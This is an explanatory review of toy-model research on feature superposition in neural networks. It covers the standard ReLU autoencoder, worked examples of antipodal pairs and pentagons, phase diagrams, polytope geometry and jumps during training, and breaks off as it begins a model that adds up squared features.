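# Toy model experiments on feature superposition in neural networks

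## Features, overlapping directions and the standard toy model

Superposition means that a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. The features lie along overlapping directions in the layer, and later parts of the network can still recover them, with some error. Researchers study superposition mostly in toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data whose features the experimenter chose.

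Research on feature superposition is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the ambitious version of this goal as reading a network "the way we read a computer program". Unlike a program's named variables, a network's activations, one number per neuron in each layer, have no labels to explain what they represent. A network would be easiest to read if each neuron represented one feature.

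Some neurons fit that picture. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves in a particular orientation, and others that respond to dog heads seen from any angle. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite this neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle common element. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

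Polysemantic neurons make the weights hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately. The problem seems to be worse in language models than in image models. Lawrence Chan, in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024), cites an attempt to have GPT-4 label the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of them received a short explanation that captured more than half of the neuron's variance.

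One circuit in InceptionV1 suggested why a neuron might respond to unrelated things. A middle layer contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no clean car neuron, and the car feature is instead spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. So the network separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

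### Features as directions

If a feature can be spread over many neurons, the neuron is the wrong unit for describing it. The usual replacement is a direction. The activations of a layer of width $m$ form a vector $h$ with $m$ entries, which is a point in $m$-dimensional space. Each feature $i$ has a feature direction $w_i$ in that space, and when several features are active at once the layer holds their weighted sum,

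$$h = \sum_i x_i w_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$. A clean neuron is the special case in which $w_i$ points along one neuron's axis.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which most experiments in this field build on, adds an argument based on network architecture. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. How far the hypothesis holds is unsettled, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025)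 lists it as an unsolved question.

The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues consider three. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, since a mixture of cat and car would qualify as readily as cat. Defining it as any property a human can understand is too narrow, because a protein-folding model may well detect chemical structure that no one has described yet. They settle, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Toy models avoid this difficulty because each feature is defined as one coordinate of the synthetic input.

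A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are *nearly* perpendicular. For any fixed small overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, and that polysemantic neurons are the result. The drawback is interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with its own. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small fraction of inputs, because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

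Much of the mathematics is older than the superposition hypothesis. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to natural images in the 1990s, describes each piece of data as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. Compressed sensing is the study of when one can recover a long vector from a small number of linear measurements. If at most $k$ of the $n$ entries are nonzero, about $k\log(n/k)$ suitable measurements are enough (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). But that guarantee requires a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for every input, and a network layer has a much simpler readout.

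### Polysemanticity without superposition

It is tempting to treat polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. A two-neuron example shows why they are not. Suppose that feature 1 lies along the first neuron's axis, $w_1 = (1, 0)$, and feature 2 along the second's, $w_2 = (0, 1)$. Each neuron carries one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1, 1).$$

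The first neuron's activation is now $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$ and the second's is $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$. Both neurons are polysemantic because each depends on both features. But the feature directions do not overlap ($w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$), so neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back recovers both values exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition must be defined in terms of feature directions rather than neurons, since a rotation changes what each neuron responds to without changing the dot products between directions.

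Under the definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), a set of features is in superposition if every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with at least one other, and if some decoder recovers each feature up to a stated tolerance. The second condition is needed because a plane can hold a thousand directions, but a layer represents a thousand features only if something can tell them apart. Two overlapping features in a ten-dimensional space would also meet this definition, but from here on "superposition" means the more interesting case, where the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions.

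Chan distinguishes polysemanticity, which is observed, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. Chan thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity seen in practice, but names other possible causes, such as features stored in a nonlinear format. The distinction matters because a rotation will separate a few features that merely lie at an angle to a layer's neurons, but no rotation can separate the features of a layer that holds more features than dimensions. Finding polysemantic neurons is not enough to tell which case applies to a given network. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

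### The standard model

To show that a real layer is in superposition, one would need to know its features, and nobody has a list of them. Elhage and colleagues therefore used toy models. They made up the features, passed them through a layer too narrow to hold them separately, and looked at what training produced.

The input is a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, each of them one feature. A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, compresses the input into a hidden layer, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

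$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the feature direction $w_i$. The vector $b$ holds one adjustable constant per feature, called a bias. ReLU, a standard ingredient of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the output $x'$ match the input $x$, by minimising the squared error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

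in which $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Using $W$ for both steps removes any doubt about which direction belongs to a feature, since the model writes and reads feature $i$ along the same $w_i$.

Written out for a single feature, the output splits into parts that are easy to interpret:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(|w_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Suppose feature $i$ is inactive, so its output should be zero. If the interference is negative, ReLU removes it. If it is positive but small, a negative bias can push it below zero, but the bias also shrinks the signal when feature $i$ is active. Without the ReLU, the model can't remove interference in either way and does no better than principal component analysis, the standard method for linear compression. Elhage and colleagues note that such a linear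 model never gains by representing more than $m$ features.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the geometry with colours, storing red, green and blue in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Any two of them have a dot product of $-1/2$. When the input is pure red, the standard model with zero bias computes 1 for red and $-1/2$ for each of the others before the ReLU, so the output is exactly right. When red and green are both at full strength, each comes back at half strength, and blue is still correctly zero. The three features can be recovered only if they are not all active at once. For example, a medium salmon, with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3, produces the same hidden vector as a dark red with red at 1/3 and nothing else, so no decoder could tell them apart.

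### What the experimenter can set

The statistics of the synthetic data determine whether such a condition holds, and most toy experiments change one of these statistics and retrain the model. Five settings recur across these experiments.

Importance is the weight $I_i$ in the loss. It represents how useful a feature is for a task relative to other features. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds, but much less useful to most other networks.

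Activation probability, $p$, is how often a feature is nonzero. Elhage and colleagues write it as $1 - S$, where $S$ is sparsity, and usually give every feature the same value. In real data, activation probabilities vary widely between features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a much larger synthetic data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, uses base probabilities that range from 0.0005 to 0.4.

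Magnitude is the typical size of a feature's value when it is active. In the 2022 experiments, Elhage and colleagues drew each active feature's value uniformly from between 0 and 1, a choice they call arbitrary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use on-off features, which are always 0 or 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give each feature its own average magnitude and spread.

Noise is random variation. One can add it to the input or to the hidden layer, in which case $h$ becomes $Wx$ plus a random vector. It can also come from a finite training sample, because a model may learn the sample's accidental patterns. The original experiments avoided this last kind by drawing unlimited fresh data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) set out to study models trained on finite data.

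In the simplest version of the data, features are active independently of one another. Other versions correlate them, so that some features tend to be active together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw correlated Gaussian variables, one per feature, and switch feature $i$ on when its variable passes a threshold, chosen so that the feature still fires with its intended probability. Prieto and colleagues take their correlations from text instead. Each of their features is the presence of one of 10,000 common words in a passage. The features for "December" and "Christmas" are correlated because the two words often appear in the same passage.

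Because the experimenter specifies the features in a toy model, they are known in advance. After training, one can take column $i$ of $W$ and check whether the model represents feature $i$, which other features it overlaps with, and how accurately the readout recovers it. One can also change only the activation probability and attribute any difference in geometry to that change. Neither is possible with a language model, where researchers have to estimate the features from the same activations they are trying to explain. Researchers can also use the known features to test estimation methods such as sparse autoencoders, networks that look for features by rewriting activations as sums of a few learned directions. The weakness of toy models is that the data contain only what someone thought to include. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

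### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition is simple enough to work out by hand. It has two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and both have importance 1. The hidden layer is a single number $h$.

The cautious solution, $W = [1, 0]$, keeps feature 1 and drops feature 2. The model then reproduces feature 1 perfectly and always outputs 0 for feature 2. That output is wrong by 1 whenever feature 2 is on, so the expected squared error is $p$.

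The model can instead store both features in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$. Then $h = x_1 - x_2$, and with zero bias the readout is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for feature 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for feature 2. There are four possible inputs.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability | $h$ | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
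| (0, 1) | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | $p^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The code fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the hidden layer is the same as when both are off. The expected error is $2p^2$. At $p = 0.05$, storing both features gives an expected error of 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 from dropping one. The advantage grows as the features get rarer, because a dropped feature causes error every time it occurs, while a shared dimension causes error only when both features occur together.

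By these figures, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping feature 2 whenever $p$ is below 1/2. This comparison slightly favors sharing because it leaves out the bias. Shi and colleagues point out that the bias lets a model output a dropped feature's average value, which does better than outputting zero. With $b_2 = p$, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of $p(1-p)$, or 0.0475 in the example, instead of $p$. A small positive bias also helps the shared code a little. With the best bias for each of these two choices of $W$, the crossover moves from 0.5 to about 0.38, and hardly anything changes for rare features.

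The comparison also depends on importance. If feature 2 has an importance of only 0.1, dropping it adds $0.1p$ to the loss, while sharing adds $1.1p^2$, because the important feature is also reconstructed badly when both are active. With zero biases, sharing therefore gives a lower loss only when the features are rare, with $p$ below about 0.09.

The example also shows how much depends on the ReLU. A common measure of recovery is the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. An on-off feature has variance $p(1-p)$, and the ReLU readout has an expected squared error of $p^2$ on each feature, so the share explained is

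$$1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.05$ this is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear readout explains exactly half for any $p$, because $h$ is the difference of two independent quantities with equal variance, so half of its variance comes from feature 2. The best linear guess for $x_1$ is $p + h/2$. At $p = 0.05$ it gives 0.55 instead of 1 when only feature 1 is on, and $-0.45$ instead of 0 when only feature 2 is on. Making the features rarer does not help, because the linear readout is still wrong whenever only one feature is on.

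Researchers often test for a feature in a real network by fitting a linear readout, called a probe, to the activations. A probe would get a mediocre score on both of these features, even though a readout with a ReLU could recover them almost perfectly.

### Feature dimensionality

With two features and one dimension it is obvious who shares with whom. With hundreds of features a summary number helps. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature, the share of a hidden dimension that it receives, in a form equivalent to

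$$D_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. If $w_i$ is perpendicular to every other direction, only the term $j = i$ is nonzero, the fraction equals 1, and the feature has a dimension to itself. Each overlap increases the denominator and lowers $D_i$. A feature that the model does not represent has $w_i = 0$, and its dimensionality is 0 by convention.

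Two opposite directions, such as those in $W = [1, -1]$, are called an antipodal pair. For each feature in the pair, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1^2 + (-1)^2 = 2$, so $D = 1/2$.

A regular pentagon packs five features into two dimensions as unit vectors 72 degrees apart. Seen from any one of them, two neighbours lie at 72 degrees, with a dot product of 0.309, and two others lie at 144 degrees, with a dot product of $-0.809$. The denominator is

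$$1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(-0.809)^2 = 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 2.5,$$

so each feature gets $D = 1/2.5 = 2/5$. The pentagon fits in more features per dimension than the antipodal pair does, but it also has positive interference between neighbours, which the ReLU cannot remove without help from a negative bias.

The shares sum to the number of dimensions each arrangement occupies, with 2 × 1/2 = 1 for the pair and 5 × 2/5 = 2 for the pentagon. In general, the total cannot exceed $m$. Shi and colleagues credit this bound to Scherlis and colleagues, who studied the same quantity in 2022 and called it feature capacity.

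Dimensionality describes only the arrangement of the directions, and a favorable value does not guarantee that a decoder can recover the features. If both features in the small example pointed the same way, $W = [1, 1]$, each would again have $D = 1/2$. But the hidden layer would contain only the sum $x_1 + x_2$, and when that sum is 1, no decoder could tell which feature was on.

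## Varying importance and sparsity: the 2022 Anthropic experiments

The two-feature example shows that sharing a dimension can lower the loss, but training might not find that solution. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained the standard model on features of varying importance and sparsity to see which solutions it reached. One of their smallest models had five features of decreasing importance and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was active on every input ($p = 1$), the model represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At $p = 0.2$, it stored the top four as two antipodal pairs and dropped the fifth. At $p = 0.1$, it stored all five as a pentagon.

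### Twenty features in five dimensions

The main demonstration used $n = 20$ features, a hidden width of $m = 5$ and importances $I_i = 0.7^i$. Each feature is 70% as important as the one before it, so the twentieth is about a thousandth as important as the first. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model, which is the standard model without its ReLU.

The Anthropic researchers plotted the matrix $W^TW$ to see what a model had learned. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product $w_i\cdot w_j$. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explanatory blog post, describes how to read such a plot. A diagonal entry near 1 means the model represents that feature. A nonzero entry off the diagonal means two features interfere. If a feature's whole row and column are blank, the model does not represent that feature.

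At every sparsity level, the linear model represented only the five most important features, each in its own dimension. The ReLU model did the same at $p = 1$, but it represented more features as $p$ fell. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important features still had their own. At the lowest values of $p$, every feature shared dimensions, in arrangements that went beyond antipodal pairs and included some positive dot products. Negative biases also appeared at this stage. A larger model with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances of $0.9^i$ showed what looked like the same pattern at a larger scale.

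### Feature benefit against interference

Why should one ReLU make so much difference? For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapted a formula that Saxe and colleagues had derived for networks without activation functions. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-|w_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the loss from failing to represent features. It shrinks as each $|w_i|$ approaches 1, and Elhage and colleagues call this reduction the feature benefit. The second sum is the interference.

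With three equally important features in two dimensions, a linear model that drops one and stores the other two at right angles has a total loss of 1. If it stores all three as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the first sum vanishes, but each of the six ordered pairs adds $(-1/2)^2$, for a total of 1.5. Shortening the vectors to $|w_i|^2 = 2/3$ lowers the total to exactly 1, the minimum for this arrangement, so the linear model gains nothing by storing the third feature.

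For the ReLU model, Elhage and colleagues sorted the inputs by how many features are active. An input with no active features adds to the loss only if some bias is positive. A particular set of $k$ active features occurs with probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, so when features are rare enough, inputs with a single active feature account for most of the remaining loss. With values uniform between 0 and 1, their contribution is proportional to

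$$L_1=\sum_i\int_0^1 I_i\big(x-\mathrm{ReLU}(|w_i|^2x+b_i)\big)^2dx+\sum_{i\neq j}\int_0^1 I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_i\cdot w_j)\,x+b_j\big)^2dx.$$

The two sums are again feature benefit and interference, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. On these inputs every other output should be zero, so with zero biases the ReLU removes negative interference without adding to the loss. The triangle, which gave the linear model no advantage, now has $L_1 = 0$.

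All interference can be harmless in this way only up to two features per dimension. By a standard result in geometry, at most $2m$ nonzero vectors in $m$ dimensions can have no positive dot products between them, and $m$ antipodal pairs reach that number. With more features, some pairs must have positive dot products.

The pentagon shows how much a negative bias can help. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that when exactly one feature is active at a time, the best pentagon has vectors of length 1.17 and biases of $-0.28$. The dot product of two neighbouring vectors is about 0.42, so when one feature is on at full strength, each neighbour's readout is $0.42 - 0.28 = 0.14$ instead of 0.42. When the active feature's value is below about two thirds, the bias removes the interference completely.

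The bias also lowers the signal, which is why the vectors are longer than 1. The model outputs 1.09 for a feature at full strength, 0.40 for one at half strength, and zero for values below about 0.2. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, a pentagon of five features still has a lower average squared error on inputs with one active feature, about 0.016, compared with about 0.067 for two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped and its output fixed at zero.

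These calculations leave out inputs with several active features, where the interference adds up. Negative interference is also no longer harmless in these cases, because it lowers the output of active features. Elhage and colleagues do not write out those terms. In their trained models, each feature often overlapped with only a few others, which limited the interference.

Superposition can also lower the loss with nonlinearities other than ReLU. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds for a similar model with no bias, feature values symmetric around zero, and an output step that raises each number to a fixed odd power. Cubing, for example, shrinks a small overlap far more than a signal near 1. With cubing and more than $m^3$ features, storing features without overlap lowers the loss by an amount proportional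 to $pm$, compared with outputting zeros. When $p$ is below roughly $1/m^3$, the best overlapping arrangement lowers it by an amount proportional to $pm^3$.

### The phase diagrams

In the twenty-feature runs many features changed at once, so it was hard to tell what determined how the model treated any one of them. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied a smaller case with two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature had importance 1. They varied the importance $I$ of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting map, which they call a phase diagram, shows whether the extra feature was dropped, shared the dimension with the first feature or was the only one represented.

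They compared the map with a calculation for three candidates: $W = [1, 0]$ drops the extra feature, $W = [0, 1]$ drops the first one, and $W = [1, -1]$ stores both as an antipodal pair. The boundary is easy to derive if the biases are zero. A feature that is active with probability $p$, with a value uniform on $[0, 1]$, has a mean square of $p/3$. Dropping the extra feature therefore adds $Ip/3$ to the loss, and dropping the first adds $p/3$.

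As with on-off features, the antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active. Suppose $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. The readout for feature 1 is $x_1 - x_2$, which is too low by $x_2$, and the readout for feature 2 is 0, which is also too low by $x_2$. In general, both readouts are off by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, so the pair costs

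$$\frac{p^2(1+I)}{6}.$$

Sharing has the lowest cost of the three when

$$p < \frac{2\min(1, I)}{1+I}.$$

The threshold is about 0.18 at both $I = 0.1$ and $I = 10$, though at $I = 10$ the first feature is the one that may be dropped. The more unequal the two features are in importance, the rarer they must be before sharing a dimension gives a lower loss than dropping one of them.

At $I = 1$ the formula gives a threshold of 1, so equally important features would share however common they are. Leaving out the biases favours sharing, as in the on-off example. With the best bias, dropping a feature adds a loss equal to its importance times its variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$. For $I \le 1$, the condition for sharing becomes $p < 4I/(2+5I)$. This lowers the threshold from 1 to 4/7 (about 0.57) at $I = 1$, but only from 0.18 to 0.16 at $I = 0.1$.

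The same arithmetic suggests why sharing began among the less important features in the twenty-feature model. Feature 6 is 0.7 times as important as feature 5, so putting both in one dimension is beneficial when $p$ is below about 0.51. Pairing feature 6 with feature 1, which is six times as important, is beneficial only when $p$ is below about 0.24.

Both the trained models and the calculation showed sharp boundaries. In the calculation, each candidate has a smooth loss curve, and the best $W$ jumps from one candidate to another where two curves cross. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" for any discontinuous change, even though the technical definition requires an infinitely large system. As Shi and colleagues note, the phase diagrams of the trained models show the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best available.

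In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the two-feature model without biases. Many of the best solutions resembled the three candidates, although some weights differed noticeably. McGrath also found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had not considered, in which the two features point the same way. Its weights, $W_1 \approx W_2 \approx 1/\sqrt2$, are best when both features are important and often active.

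For equally important features, this "confused feature" solution sets both outputs to the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$, and its expected loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. This is lower than the antipodal pair's loss of $p^2/3$ when $p$ is above 4/7, again the threshold, and higher when $p$ is below it. Dropping one feature and using the best bias gives the same loss as averaging. At high $p$ the problem is close to linear compression, and when two independent features have the same variance, no direction is a better principal component than any other.

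McGrath's solution also explains a blurry patch in the diagram, near the point where the three regions meet. The best weights there shift gradually from one form to another as sparsity changes. By contrast, the switch between the antipodal and confused solutions appears to be discontinuous. For some settings the loss surface has two minima, and the better one can be much harder to reach in training.

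Elhage and colleagues made a second diagram, for three features in two dimensions. Here the other two features can also form an antipodal pair, leaving the extra feature a dimension to itself. With zero biases, this arrangement has a loss of $p^2/3$, while pairing the extra feature with one of the others has a loss of $p^2(1+I)/6$. The extra feature should therefore share a dimension when it is less important than the other two and have its own when it is more important. The trained models again showed sharp boundaries between strategies.

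The calculation for this diagram left out the triangle, in which all three features share two dimensions. This omission probably matters little when the features are equally important. When two features in a triangle are active, each loses the smaller of its own value and half the other's, and the expected square of that loss is 1/16. For rare features, the total expected squared loss over the three pairs is about $3p^2/8$, slightly more than the $p^2/3$ for one antipodal pair and one separate feature.

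### Identical features form polytopes

The diagrams show sharing as a single outcome. To study how features share dimensions, Elhage and colleagues gave $n = 400$ independent features the same importance and the same activation probability $p$. They used a hidden layer of width $m = 30$ and trained models at different values of $p$. The exact sizes mattered little as long as there were many more features than dimensions. Doubling the width doubled the number of features the model learned.

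Because $|w_i|^2$ is close to 1 for a represented feature and close to 0 for a dropped one, the sum of these squares roughly counts the features a model represents. Dividing $m$ by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per feature. As features became sparser, this average fell unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. On the plateau at 1/2, the features formed antipodal pairs, and this arrangement persisted over a wide range of sparsity. This fits the geometric limit on negative interference, since one-half dimension per feature is the tightest packing possible without positive overlaps.

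The dimensionality $D_i$ of individual features clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction corresponded to a particular shape whose corners are the feature directions.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | no |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | no |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | yes |
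| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | yes |

A square antiprism resembles a cube with its top face rotated 45 degrees. Dropped features formed another cluster at 0. No cluster appeared at 1, where Elhage and colleagues had expected to find features with a dimension to themselves. They explain that when equally important features are all active all the time, nothing in the data favours individual features over mixtures of them, so the model's directions are arbitrary.

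Several of these shapes also appear in the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. The one-active loss explains the resemblance. If every represented feature has length 1 and every bias is zero, the feature benefit is constant, so minimizing the loss means placing points on a sphere so that they overlap as little as possible. Unlike electrons, however, these points "repel" each other only when their directions are less than 90 degrees apart.

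Although the hidden layer had 30 dimensions, the shapes had only one, two or three because the models divided the hidden space into small perpendicular subspaces, each holding one shape. Features in different subspaces do not interfere, which reduces the chance that many overlapping features are active at once. The same division explains why some fractions seem to be missing, such as 3/5 for the triangular bipyramid, which has five corners in three dimensions. The bipyramid consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it, so three of its features have a dimensionality of 2/3 and the other two have 1/2.

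Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, later tied these shapes to a general property. They trained 3,200 models with 1,024 equally important features, hidden widths from 16 to 512 and activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.01. The dimensionalities always summed to roughly $m$, the largest total possible, with small shortfalls when features were very sparse. They then proved that if the sum is exactly $m$, the features must fall into groups in perpendicular subspaces, with each group forming a tight frame. The vectors in a tight frame are spread so evenly that their squared projections onto any direction in the subspace add up to the same total. For a triangle of unit vectors, that total is 3/2, and each feature's dimensionality is the reciprocal, 2/3.

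This theorem covers all the shapes in the table, but it also covers other arrangements. The numbers of features and dimensions determine a tight frame's shape only in the simplest cases, such as the triangle and the tetrahedron, which have one more feature than dimensions. Larger sets of vectors can be tight frames without forming a regular shape.

The structure was also less tidy in some runs. In a later note, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, reported that cleaner shapes often formed when more features had to fit into the same space, especially at high sparsity. Longer training also seemed to help.

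### Changing one feature of a pentagon

Features in a real network vary in frequency and importance. To study a simple case of this, Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each with $p = 0.05$, which form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. They then changed the frequency of only one feature.

As the feature became more frequent, its neighbours moved away from it, and as it became rarer, the others moved closer. The pentagon changed shape smoothly until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, or active on roughly 2% of inputs. Below that frequency, the best solution arranged the other four features in two antipodal pairs and dropped the rare one.

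Training often settled on the worse of the two shapes, pentagon or antipodal pairs, so Elhage and colleagues trained each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. They also plotted the losses of the failed runs, which fell on one smooth curve for pentagons and another for antipodal pairs. The shape changed where the two curves crossed, which confirmed that the collapse was a first-order phase change. The result also shows that a slight difference in a feature's frequency can determine whether a model represents it at all.

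Varying the importance of features had the same kind of effect. The shape distorted gradually, then suddenly switched to another. Correlations between features also changed the geometry, mainly by affecting which features shared a subspace. Elhage and colleagues took these results to suggest that the regular shapes might still help describe irregular data, but said a full theory was still far off.

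### Jumps during training

The shapes also form abruptly. Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of every feature during a training run in which many identical features ended up in antipodal pairs. Individual features stayed at one value for a while and then jumped to another, and some swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models are made up of many such small jumps.

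Chen and colleagues found a mathematical reason for the jumps in a smaller case, with two hidden dimensions and only one feature active at a time. They proved that certain regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero in every direction. Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, so it slows near such a point. The loss stays almost flat until the weights drift far enough away to descend towards the next one.

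Their experiments with six features matched this account. They started training near a square (two antipodal pairs), with small random changes to the weights. The loss then fell through a series of plateaus at the values predicted for known critical points. In some runs the square turned into a pentagon, and then the bias of the one dropped feature became positive. As the loss fell, an estimate of the solution's complexity rose in matching steps. This estimate reflects how many parameters the solution constrains.

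The hexagon is the best polygon in this setting, with a loss of 0.048 compared with 0.069 for the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never observed training move from a pentagon to a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues had also noted that their models would not store six independent features as a hexagon, although their data sometimes had several features active at once, which increases the loss from the hexagon's many overlaps. A trained model's geometry can therefore depend on the path of training as well as on the data.

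### Replications and doubts about the geometry

Other researchers quickly reproduced the main results, and several of their reports appear in the comments published with the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the demonstrations of superposition, the phase diagrams and the experiment with identical features. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clusters of dimensionality and the jumps during training. McGrath, Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn each replicated some of the experiments. Several of these groups wrote their own code from an early description of the work, so a programming error in the original is unlikely to explain the results.

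*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduced the two-feature antipodal solution exactly and the large-scale pattern of phases statistically. It did not attempt to reproduce the full set of shapes.

The replications establish that this model behaves as described, but other models may not. Sachan found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, some of which seemed to produce more polysemanticity than others. Elhage and colleagues wrote that parts of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly specific to their toy model. They expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to one feature, but they were much less sure that the geometry and the jumps during training would carry over.

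Later work with larger toy models somewhat supports this caution. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the standard model with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 of them active per input. They associate antipodal pairs and other regular shapes with models that have few dimensions and few active features. When both numbers are large, they could predict the model's behaviour well by treating the overlaps between represented features as random, without reference to any particular shape.

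When the hidden layer was narrow, these larger models still gave some features long vectors and others almost none, even though all the features had the same frequency and importance. A feature's absence from a trained model therefore does not by itself show that it was rarer or less useful than the features the model kept.

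## A solvable model of how features share dimensions

The calculations behind the ReLU model's shapes compared a few candidate arrangements, and the rest of the results came from training. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the ReLU with squaring. The resulting model is simpler and gives an exact answer to a more general question: how large a share of a limited number of dimensions should each feature get?

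### A network that adds up squares

Their network computes something from its features instead of compressing and recovering them. Its target is a single number, a weighted sum of squares:

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2.$$

The coefficient $v_i$ acts as the importance of feature $i$, although it belongs to the target and does not weight the errors. A network with $n$ neurons could square each feature separately, but this one has only $m$. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds the results to a bias:

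$$\tilde y = |Wx|^2 + b.$$

Training minimises the average of $(\tilde y - y)^2$. The features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

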